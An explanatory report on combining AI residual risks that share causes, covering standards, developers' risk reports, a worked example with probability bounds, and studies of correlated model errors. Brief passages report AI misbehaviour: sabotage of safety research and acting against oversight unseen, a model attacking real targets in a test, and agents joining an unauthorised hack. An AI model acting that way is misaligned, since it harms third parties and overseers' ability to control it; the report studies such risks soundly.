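# Adding up AI risks that share causes and have heavy tails: what a single residual-risk figure shows and hides

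## What is a single residual-risk figure, and who asks for one?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A company that offers an AI system will usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it, and have people monitor what it does. These measures lower the risk but don't remove it. A single residual-risk figure combines the remaining risk from all the ways the system could do harm into one value, such as an amount of money per year, a probability of catastrophe, or a grade like "low".

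People want a single figure mostly because they have decisions that depend on it. An AI developer's executives must either release a model or hold it back, however many risks they are worried about. A regulator wants a figure to compare with a limit. An insurer has to set a single premium and a single maximum payout. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that quantitative scores also make comparison and aggregation easier, but that they can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It adds that established risk-management standards do not require risk to be expressed as a single value.

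### From a list of risks to a total

A risk assessment usually starts as a list of risk lines. Each line is one hazard with its own estimated probability and loss. For an AI customer-service product, one line might be a leak of customer records and another dangerous medical advice.

The US standards agency NIST, in *Framing Risk* (2023), describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The most common way to combine the two is to multiply them. If a leak has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $50 million, the product is $1 million a year. This is the expected loss, the average over a very long run of identical years. It describes any particular year poorly, because the leak costs nothing in about 98 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other two.

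Expected losses in the same currency can be listed in one column and totaled, but the list doesn't show whether the risks tend to occur together.

Two risks are independent if the failure of one system leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. Suppose two oversight layers (checks that should catch a dangerous output or action) are both filters, and each misses one dangerous request in 20. If they are independent, the second filter misses one in 20 of the dangerous requests that got past the first, so one in 400 gets past both. Now suppose the same team trained both filters on the same examples, and both miss exactly the same requests. The second filter then adds nothing, and one dangerous request in 20 gets through. Testing each filter alone would give the same error rate in both cases.

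The shared training in the second case is a common cause, meaning one fault or condition that makes several systems or safeguards fail together. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a real example in August 2026. According to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the outside contractors who rate the company's models worked for eleven months without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The lapse covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so one error removed both the safeguard and the record that might have shown it was missing. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

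An acceptance rule is the stated test that a residual risk must pass before a system can enter or stay in service. It may limit the average loss or the probability of a very bad year. Who sets the rule varies by industry. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies mostly set their own thresholds.

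### How official texts define the total

People discussing total residual risk most often mention three texts: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Article 9 of the EU AI Act, and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. All three include some notion of overall residual risk, but none prescribes a method for deriving it from the individual risks.

The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from 2023, and the agency is now revising it. Its central part is a table of outcomes that an organisation should achieve. One of these, Manage 1.4 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), is that the organisation documents its negative residual risks, which NIST defines in a parenthesis as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This is the definition that people often attribute to NIST, but the framework also contains a second one, taken from an ISO vocabulary, "risk remaining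 after risk treatment".

The two definitions do not quite match. If a filter removes nine-tenths of a risk, the last tenth clearly remains after treatment, but it is much less clear that it counts as "unmitigated", since somebody did mitigate it. Read literally, the definition in Manage 1.4 covers only the risks that nobody has treated and leaves out what remains of the others. NIST presumably did not intend that, so the second definition is safer to use.

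NIST gives no formula or unit for the "sum", and does not say how to treat risks that share a cause. It also lets organisations use quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods to measure risk, and a sum of qualitative ratings, such as "low" plus "low", has no agreed meaning. Under another outcome, Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that residual negative risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, but NIST explicitly does not prescribe that tolerance. An organisation that follows the framework therefore chooses both how to compute the total and what to compare it with.

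Article 9 of the AI Act is binding law for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 5, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, current to July 2026, sets two tests. The provider's measures must reduce both the residual risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk" to a level that is "judged to be acceptable". A system could therefore pass the test for every hazard and still fail the overall one. The overall test is a real improvement on judging each hazard separately, but the article contains no procedure for getting from the first test to the second, and it doesn't specify who judges.

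Other paragraphs come near the subject without settling it:

- Paragraph 3 confines the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so even the "overall" risk is not everything that could go wrong.
- Paragraph 4 obliges providers to consider the possible interaction that results from applying the Act's requirements together. This concerns interaction between requirements, which is a different matter from two hazards with one cause.
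- Paragraph 8 calls for testing against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. These are thresholds for tests, and the article does not connect them to the overall judgement.

Paragraph 2 describes a process that runs through the lifecycle of "a high-risk AI system", in the singular. On that wording, a company with ten systems on the same model could arguably assess each one separately. Each assessment could be sound even if nobody looked at all ten together and considered the risks they share.

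ISO 14971 is older than the AI Act and is not about AI in general, though it covers software that serves as a medical device. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2019) in March 2025. BSI, the British standards body, explains the relevant change in *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*. Under the previous edition, a manufacturer first compared the overall residual risk with its acceptance criteria, and considered the device's benefits only if the risk did not meet them. It was unclear which criteria applied at the first step, or which individual risks belonged in the evaluation. The 2019 edition has a single step, in which the manufacturer weighs the contributions of all residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use. The manufacturer must also record its evaluation method and criteria in the risk management plan. BSI says the risks should be considered together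 because several small ones can combine into an unexpectedly large one. If the result is unacceptable, the manufacturer can add controls, change the device or restrict its use. If these measures fail, it must abandon development.

Manufacturers choose their own method for evaluating the overall residual risk, but the accompanying guidance, ISO/TR 24971, says that this "cannot be achieved by adding all individual risks numerically". The quotation is from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), an identical national edition. The guidance gives three reasons. First, the probabilities belong to different harms of different severity. Second, some probabilities rest on good data, others on expert guesswork, and some, such as the probability of a software failure, may be impossible to estimate. Third, the severity categories in ordinary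 use are too broad to combine.

The guidance lists several alternatives without preferring one. A manufacturer might plot all the risks on one chart and look for clusters close to the limit, compare the device with similar ones already on sale, or bring in experts with some independence from the design team. According to the guidance, further investigation may also be appropriate where risks are interdependent, through their causes or through the controls on them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends fault trees for this, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its causes. Of the three texts, only this one comes with explicit advice on shared causes, which appears in a companion document and is not a requirement.

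NIST's definition and the ISO guidance therefore disagree on whether the total is a sum, though perhaps less than it seems. NIST's parenthesis belongs to an outcome about documentation and could mean little more than "everything that is left". The ISO guidance is for people who carry out the evaluation, and its reasons against adding are good, but they concern unlike harms and poor data. If every loss were in dollars and every probability were exact, those reasons would disappear, and evaluators would still need to know whether the risks occur together.

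### How developers report what remains

Anthropic has published two general Risk Reports in 2026, one in February and one in August. They cover all of the company's activities, including models it uses only internally. In the February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed four categories of catastrophic risk and rated each in words. The August ratings below come from the account by rud.is.

| Category | February 2026 | August 2026 |
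|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (in August: misalignment in high-stakes settings) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Raised, to no more than low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

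rud.is describes the August rating for automated research as unchanged, but the February table has "very low", so this rating seems to have gone up too. Axios also reported the rise in the misalignment rating in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and linked it to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's overall conclusion in February was a judgement, not a total of its four risk ratings. The company held that risks were low in each category and that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A total would have been hard to compute anyway, because the categories overlap. Anthropic defined the sabotage category largely by its effect on other catastrophes. A model that tampers with safety research, for example, raises the probability of later disasters that belong to other categories. In a footnote, the company calculated the expected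 harm from sabotage as probability times loss. If AI models raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage is about half as large as the expected harm from that catastrophe.

The August report goes further towards a formula. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out its structure. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after mitigation, from all the misaligned computations that its models perform. For the dangers that the company has mapped, it divides this into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is the product of three factors:

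expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

That is effectively a sum of risk lines, but Anthropic does not put numbers into it. It argues in words that various factors are low or very low, and its verdict is also verbal. thezvi calls the decomposition an accounting identity, true by definition, and doubts that anyone knows how to do the addition.

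The parts of that argument share the premise that current models have little ability to act against oversight without leaving traces. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so several "low" factors could turn out wrong at once. Anthropic's claims pointed to "very low" risk from the dangers it had mapped, but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. That caution seems right, given that the UK AI Security Institute had just reported that Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test. However, a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the estimated risk is higher or the estimate is less certain.

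Verbal grades have other weaknesses. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of the change but not its size. In June the company corrected a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section (Anthropic, 2026). A grade can also be lower than the argument for it justifies. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the February case on automated research, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" grade.

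A list of risks can also omit one entirely. Offensive hacking is not one of Anthropic's four categories and has no rating of its own, although, according to rud.is, it was the biggest driver of change in the August report. Any total of the four categories would have counted it only where it affected the misalignment rating.

Anthropic describes remaining risk in words, category by category, and publishes no summed figure. Other developers appear to do much the same. Ziosi and colleagues found in February 2026 that developers' safety frameworks tend to treat the acceptability of each risk separately, and often omit the aggregation of risks or leave it implicit. The frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a dangerous field that trigger a response. OpenAI and Anthropic use a series of thresholds that bring increasingly strict safeguards, while Meta uses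 them more as triggers for stopping development or release. Because the finding concerns companies' decision rules, it is weaker evidence about what OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published in any particular system card since.

One reason for the absence is that financial loss, mass casualties, discrimination and the erosion of public trust have no obvious common unit. Another is the question of whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole unacceptable, which Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem. Other industries do have methods for combining risks, ranging from a weighted sum to models that represent interdependence explicitly, and some standards allow one risk to increase if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. There is little research on whether any of this transfers to frontier AI. Still, pressure to say what is acceptable is growing, for instance through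 the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with its acceptance criteria and safety margins.

### Ten services on one base model

A small example lets us compare methods on the same facts. A hypothetical company owns ten AI services that do jobs such as drafting contracts, answering patients' questions and approving refunds. All ten run on one base model, a general AI model on which many products can be built. The numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

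| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Services on the base model | 10 |
| Chance that a given service has a serious failure in a year | 1% |
| Cost of one serious failure | $100 million |
| Expected loss for all ten | $10 million a year |
| Largest loss the owner can absorb in a year | $600 million |
| Acceptance rule | Five or more failures in a year: probability of at most 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) |

The 1% is a residual probability, with every safeguard already in operation. Each service can have at most one serious failure a year. The expected loss on one risk line is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the total expected loss on ten such lines is $10 million.

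The acceptance rule instead concerns very bad years. Five failures cost $500 million, which the owner can still pay. A sixth would use up the owner's $600 million, and the owner could not cover a seventh. Setting the threshold at five therefore leaves room for one more failure. The limit of 1 in 2,000 allows five or more failures in about one year out of 2,000, if conditions never change.

The example is deliberately simpler than a real case. Every loss is in dollars, every failure costs the same and every probability is exact, so the ISO guidance's objections to adding don't apply and the owner can add up the ten lines. But to apply the acceptance rule, the owner needs the probability of five or more failures in the same year, which the table doesn't give. The 1% is the probability of failure for each service considered alone. A fault in the base model might affect one service, or all ten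 in the same week.

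## What does adding the risks together get right, and what does it hide?

The owner of the ten services can get two figures by addition: the expected loss of $10 million a year, and 10% from the ten failure probabilities. Neither is the probability of five or more failures that the acceptance rule limits. Someone who speaks of "the total risk" could mean any of three quantities:

- the expected loss
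- the probability of at least one failure in a year
- the probability of many failures in the same year, here five or more

Adding the risks together gives the exact expected loss and an upper limit on the probability of at least one failure. It also gives an upper limit on the probability of many failures at once, but that limit is so high that it is nearly useless.

### Expected losses add, whatever the dependence

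If nothing about the services changed for 10,000 years, each service would fail in about 100 of those years, so the ten together would have about 1,000 failures. At $100 million each, these would cost $100 billion, or $10 million a year. The average would be the same whether the failures came one at a time or ten at a time.

Mathematicians call this property linearity of expectation. If X₁ to Xₙ are the losses on n risk lines and E stands for the long-run average, then

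E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ]

The equation holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it requires the total loss to equal the sum of the losses on the lines. If some losses occur only when several services fail in the same year, the expected total also depends on how likely the services are to fail together. Suppose a year with five or more failures also did $2 billion of damage to other companies, which no line includes. If the services fail independently, this adds about $48 a year to the expected loss, because such years almost never happen. If all ten always fail together, it adds $20 million a year, twice the original total.

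The probability on each line must also be the one that applies in real operation. If the contract service can pass corrupted text to the refund service, a test of the refund service alone will miss some of its failures. Banks have a similar problem with loans in foreign currency, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, discusses in its 2009 review of bank practice, *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks*. A bank that measures currency risk and default risk separately can underestimate the total, because a change in the exchange rate also makes borrowers more likely to default.

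### The sum is a ceiling on the probability of at least one failure

The same 10,000 years show why. A thousand failures can fall in at most a thousand different years, so at least one failure happens in at most 10% of years. In general, for any events A₁ to Aₙ,

P(at least one of A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The two sides are equal when no two services fail in the same year. If the services are independent, the probability that none fails is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, so the probability of at least one failure is 9.6%. If all ten always fail together, the thousand failures occur in only 100 separate years, and the probability is 1%.

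Adding the risks is therefore cautious here, but often only slightly. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) proved in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* that even knowing that every pair of events is independent can lower the upper bound by at most a quarter.

The probability of at least one failure is a misleading measure of safety on its own. Moving from ten independent services to ten that always fail together cuts that probability from 9.6% to 1%, but each year with a failure then costs $1 billion, and the owner can absorb only $600 million.

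### How likely can five or more failures be?

If the services fail independently, the probability of exactly five failures is 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five services from ten. Adding the much smaller terms for six to ten failures gives 0.000000024, or about one year in 41 million. The acceptance rule allows one year in 2,000, so the company passes with a probability about 20,000 times below the limit.

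If all ten always fail together, any year with a failure has five or more, which happens in one year out of 100. The company now exceeds its limit by a factor of 20, even though the ten risk lines and the expected loss are the same.

It is tempting to treat this as the worst case, but it isn't. The 1,000 failures in 10,000 years could fill 200 years with exactly five failures each. Nobody can fit in more such years, because each uses up at least five failures. The highest possible probability of five or more is therefore 200 in 10,000, or 2%. This is an instance of Markov's inequality. If N is the number of failures in a year,

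P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N] / k

Here E[N] is 0.1 and k is 5, so the limit is 0.02. The probability reaches this limit if a bad year has probability 0.02 and five services, picked at random, fail in every bad year. Each service then has a ½ chance of failing in a bad year, so its failure probability is 0.02 × ½ = 0.01, as the example requires.

| How the failures fall | At least one failure | Five or more failures | Expected loss |
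|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 10% | Never | $10 million |
| Independently | 9.6% | 1 year in 41 million | $10 million |
| All ten together | 1% | 1 year in 100 | $10 million |
| Exactly five at a time, at random | 2% | 1 year in 50 | $10 million |

Perfect dependence is less dangerous than the last arrangement because all ten services fail in the same year, when five failures are enough to meet the rule. The other five failures could have counted towards another bad year. Which arrangement is worst depends on the threshold. If the threshold is all ten failing at once, the probability can be at most 0.1/10, or 1%, and perfect dependence reaches that ceiling. The union bound is the same inequality with a threshold of one failure (k = 1).

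Statisticians use this result when they test many hypotheses at once and are willing to accept a few false positives but not many. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, showed how to keep the probability of k or more false positives within a limit α without any assumption about how the tests depend on each other. It is enough to run each of s tests with a false-positive probability of kα/s. The probability of k or more false positives can then be as high as α, for example if they always occur together in k randomly chosen tests, like the random five above. For the ten services, the formula gives 5 × 0.0005/10, or 0.00025. An owner who knew nothing about dependence would have to cut each service's failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4,000 to be sure of meeting the rule.

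Finding the worst case is easy for ten identical services. It is difficult when the losses differ in size and shape, according to Côté and Wang (2026) in *The upper copula capacity*, and researchers have exact answers only for some classes of risk.

### Partial knowledge of dependence

An owner usually knows something about how the services' failures are related. Engineers might compare the services two at a time and find that each pair fails independently. Even then, the probability that all the services fail together can be much higher than it would be under full independence.

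*Some Results on Generalized Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures under Dependence* (2025) gives an inequality, due to Dey and Bhandari, that shows how much it helps to know the probabilities that larger groups of services fail together. For a given group size m, the probability that all m services fail together is added up over every possible group. Dividing that sum by the number of groups of m that five services contain gives an upper bound on the probability of five or more failures. When m is 1, this is Markov's inequality again.

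| What the owner knows | Ceiling on five or more failures |
|---|---|
| Each service's own probability | 0.02 |
| Also that every pair is independent | 0.00045 |
| Also that every group of three is independent | 0.000012 |
| Also that every group of four is independent | 0.00000042 |
| Also that every group of five is independent | 0.000000025 |

The ceiling for pairs is just under the owner's limit of 0.0005, but it is almost 19,000 times the figure for full independence. The services can reach this ceiling. Suppose that over 100,000 years, exactly five services, chosen at random, fail in each of 45 years, and exactly one, also random, fails in each of another 9,775. Every service then fails in 1% of years and every pair is exactly independent, yet five services fail in the same year about once in 2,200 years.

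So the company would pass if its engineers could be certain about the pairs, but a correlation of little more than 0.001 in every pair would lift the ceiling above the limit. For two services with equal failure probabilities, correlation is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. At a correlation of little more than 0.001, each pair would fail together about 1.1 times in 10,000 years instead of once, and no operating record could reveal that difference.

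De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty*, proved a more general and more worrying result. If an assessor cannot rule out even weak positive dependence between losses, the losses may behave as if independent up to a certain size and move in perfect step beyond it. Data from ordinary years would not reveal this. In their example, a lender has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% probability of default, and the correlation between them is below 0.1. The worst-case once-in-a-thousand-years loss is 50 times what the lender would calculate from data that did not yet include such an event.

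These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that real systems fail this way. But they show which claims separate probabilities can support. An owner whose rule concerns joint failure needs evidence about how the services fail together, and evidence about pairs of services may not be enough.

### Why more services eventually stop helping

Insurers pool risks because the total of many independent losses varies less, relative to its size, than any one of them. The usual measure of this variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. The variance is in squared dollars, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars.

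Let n risk lines each have expected loss μ and variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation over all pairs. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which average ρσ² each:

Var(total) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The expected total is nμ. Dividing the standard deviation by it gives the relative risk:

relative risk = (σ/μ) × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n)

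If ρ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive, it levels off at (σ/μ) × √ρ, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of lines, so the covariances eventually make up almost all of the variance. The figures below are for services like those in the example.

| Number of services | Relative risk, independent | Relative risk, average correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
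| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

If losses from different services have a correlation of 0.1, adding services never makes the total steadier, relative to its size, than the total from ten independent services. A company that grows from 100 services to 1,000 on the same base model has ten times the expected loss, and its total is barely steadier relative to its size.

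However, variance is a poor guide to the probability of breaching the acceptance rule. When all ten services fail together, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $99 million. When five random services fail at a time, the standard deviation is $70 million and the average correlation is only 0.44, but a breach is twice as likely. BIS similarly argues that correlation tables in banking tend to understate how strongly extreme losses go together, because the tables rest on average behaviour.

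### Is addition at least cautious?

Adding risks together is simple and transparent, as its defenders usually say. Anyone can check the sum, whereas BIS found that models of dependence were hard to validate and that sophistication could create unwarranted confidence. Defenders usually also say that addition errs on the safe side, but that depends on what one adds and which quantity one wants.

Financial regulators sometimes add risks together. *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation*, a 2010 BIS review, compares several sets of rules. Under the main part of Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, a bank's minimum capital was the sum of separate charges for credit, market and operational risk. Canadian life insurers also added their main charges. The standard formula of Solvency II, an EU insurance regime then still in preparation, mostly used correlations of 0.25 between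 risk types. With that correlation, two charges of $100 million combine to √(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100), or about $158 million, instead of $200 million. A supervisor who requires the full $200 million gives the firm no credit for diversification, which seems prudent when nobody can estimate the correlations well.

But these charges are already estimates of large losses. The entries on an AI risk list are often expected losses or probabilities, so their sum has no such caution built in. The owner's $10 million is a correct average and looks safe against a capacity of $600 million, but it would be the same figure if all ten services always failed together.

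Even adding up estimates of large losses can understate the total. Banks often use Value-at-Risk, the smallest loss that they have at most a stated probability of exceeding. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) says that Value-at-Risk "may add up the wrong way". At a probability of 1%, for example, each service has a Value-at-Risk of zero, because it costs nothing in 99% of years, so the ten figures add up to zero. Yet if the services are independent, at least one fails in 9.6% of years and two or more fail in about 0.4%, so the Value-at-Risk for all ten together is $100 million. If five random services fail at a time, it is $500 million.

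Adding risks together is usually considered safe because it amounts to assuming perfect correlation. BIS gives this explanation too, but warns that the true total can occasionally exceed the sum. Perfect correlation does make Value-at-Risk add exactly, but it isn't the worst possible assumption, as Embrechts and Höing also point out. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) traced such mistakes to applying rules that hold for normal distributions (bell curves) and their close relatives too widely. Rare, all-or-nothing failures have a very different distribution, so those rules may not hold for them.

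Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of years, is one measure that can be added safely. It is $100 million for each of the ten services, so their combined expected shortfall cannot exceed $1 billion, however the services depend on one another. If they are independent, it is about $144 million, and an owner who relied on the $1 billion ceiling would reject a group of services that easily meets the acceptance rule.

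The sum of individual failure probabilities is a valid upper limit on the probability of at least one failure, provided that each probability already includes the effects of interactions between components, users and the environment. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that these interactions invalidate approaches that add up individual failure probabilities. This is too strong as a general claim, but it is right about the probability of several failures happening together. They also observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependence.

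### Counting one event twice

Addition can also overstate the expected loss by counting one event more than once. Suppose attackers trick the service that answers patients' questions into revealing medical records. An assessor might enter this one event as a data leak, a security breach and a regulatory penalty, each with a probability of 1% and the full cost of $100 million. The three entries add up to an expected loss of $3 million, but the true figure is $1 million. The probabilities add up to 3%, which is still a valid upper limit on the chance that any of the three occurs, although the actual chance is 1%.

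Such overlaps are hard to avoid because risk categories rarely have clear boundaries. A bank's portfolio of traded bonds carries market, credit and operational risk, and BIS acknowledges that the categories in financial regulation are partly arbitrary. Anthropic's overlapping risk categories have the same problem.

On a list, double counting looks much like a common cause, because in both cases several entries always come true together. But three entries for one leak describe a single loss of $100 million, while ten services with one faulty base model can produce ten separate losses. An assessor who mistook the ten services for duplicates and kept only one entry would cut the expected loss from $10 million to $1 million and remove the possibility of a $1 billion year from the list.

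## Do AI systems and their safeguards fail together?

The owner of the ten services needs to know how far their failures are from being independent. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving many AI models the same tasks and counting how often the models go wrong together. They nearly always find more joint errors than they would expect if the models failed independently. The implications for rare and expensive failures are much less certain, because nobody has a large sample of those.

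AI systems can share a base model, training data, training methods or an oversight process, and any of these can be a common cause of failure. The basic explanation of why separately made systems fail together comes from research on human programmers, done before modern AI.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating with each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a mistake in one version does no harm. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

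Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence predicts. Later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometric calculations. Some supporters of multiversion programming objected. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures are independent, so using several versions could still be better than using one.

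Eckhardt and Lee had already offered a theoretical reason. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. A program's overall failure probability, p, is the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Two teams that work separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and the average of that over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

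If two programs each fail on a fraction p of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on p² of inputs. Any variation in difficulty across inputs raises that figure. Suppose that half of all teams write programs that fail on any given input from the hardest 2%, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average, but two programs fail together on 0.5% of them, which is 50 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. This happens even if the teams never communicate, because they are all working on the same problem.

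The same reasoning applies to the ten services if years take the place of inputs. Suppose something, perhaps a faulty update, goes wrong with the base model in 2% of years, and each service then fails with probability ½. In other years no service fails. Each service still has a 1% failure probability, and within any year the services fail independently. But five or more fail in 62% of the bad years, or about one year in 80 overall, which is 25 times the owner's limit.

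*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to two different roles, such as a model that writes code and another that checks it. The probability that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both. It can also be negative, as Littlewood and Miller showed for versions that teams deliberately develop by different methods. When it is negative, the two systems fail together less often than independent ones would.

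Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They used the same specification, the same 200-case entry test and a million random cases. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

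Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points. Instead, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Using different tools and languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

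Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failed cases, from 387 for single programs to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but had almost no effect on the shared one. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419.

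### One base model

Every product that runs on a base model inherits its faults. If the model misreads a certain kind of sentence, a contract service and a refund service that run on it can both make that mistake. A faulty update to the model also reaches both services on the same day.

The closest measurements compare repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does this for Fermi estimation, in which the model roughly estimates a quantity. In one setting, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Within a single question, repeated answers scattered almost independently around the model's own average, but that average was itself wrong, and asking again does not reduce this error.

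Code shows a similar pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and then simulated majority votes among the programs. Voting in groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed overall, but less than 30% when the programs came from a single model.

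Many copies of similar systems have also gone wrong together in practice. Tieman and Markou (2026) report in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that hundreds of AI agents in the 2026 Hugging Face hack took part in harmful activity that no operator had authorised, and that refusals were rare. If each agent's willingness to refuse had been an independent safeguard, so many agents should have produced many refusals. But the agents were also coordinating with one another, so the case doesn't separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of coordination.

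These figures don't directly give the correlation between the ten services. The studies gave every model the same task, whereas the services do ten different jobs, and a fault in how the model reads contracts may never affect refunds. That should make the services less correlated than repeated answers to one question. But an update, an outage or a newly discovered way to manipulate the model could affect all ten at once, and none of these studies includes such events.

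Owners may not know that two products are built on the same base. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

### Overlapping training data

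Models from different companies learn largely from the same public text and code, so gaps and common errors in that material can turn up in all the models.

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison between models. They used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This avoids counting two good models as similar merely because both are usually right.

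| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, if both wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. The hiring test gives a better idea of the practical effect. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected was much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

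Later studies in specialised fields also found that models make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question about Colombian law wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

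These studies cannot prove that training data is the cause, because models from different companies also have similar architectures and are given the same hard questions. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different data.

### Similar training methods

Kim and colleagues estimated that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and that sharing an architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

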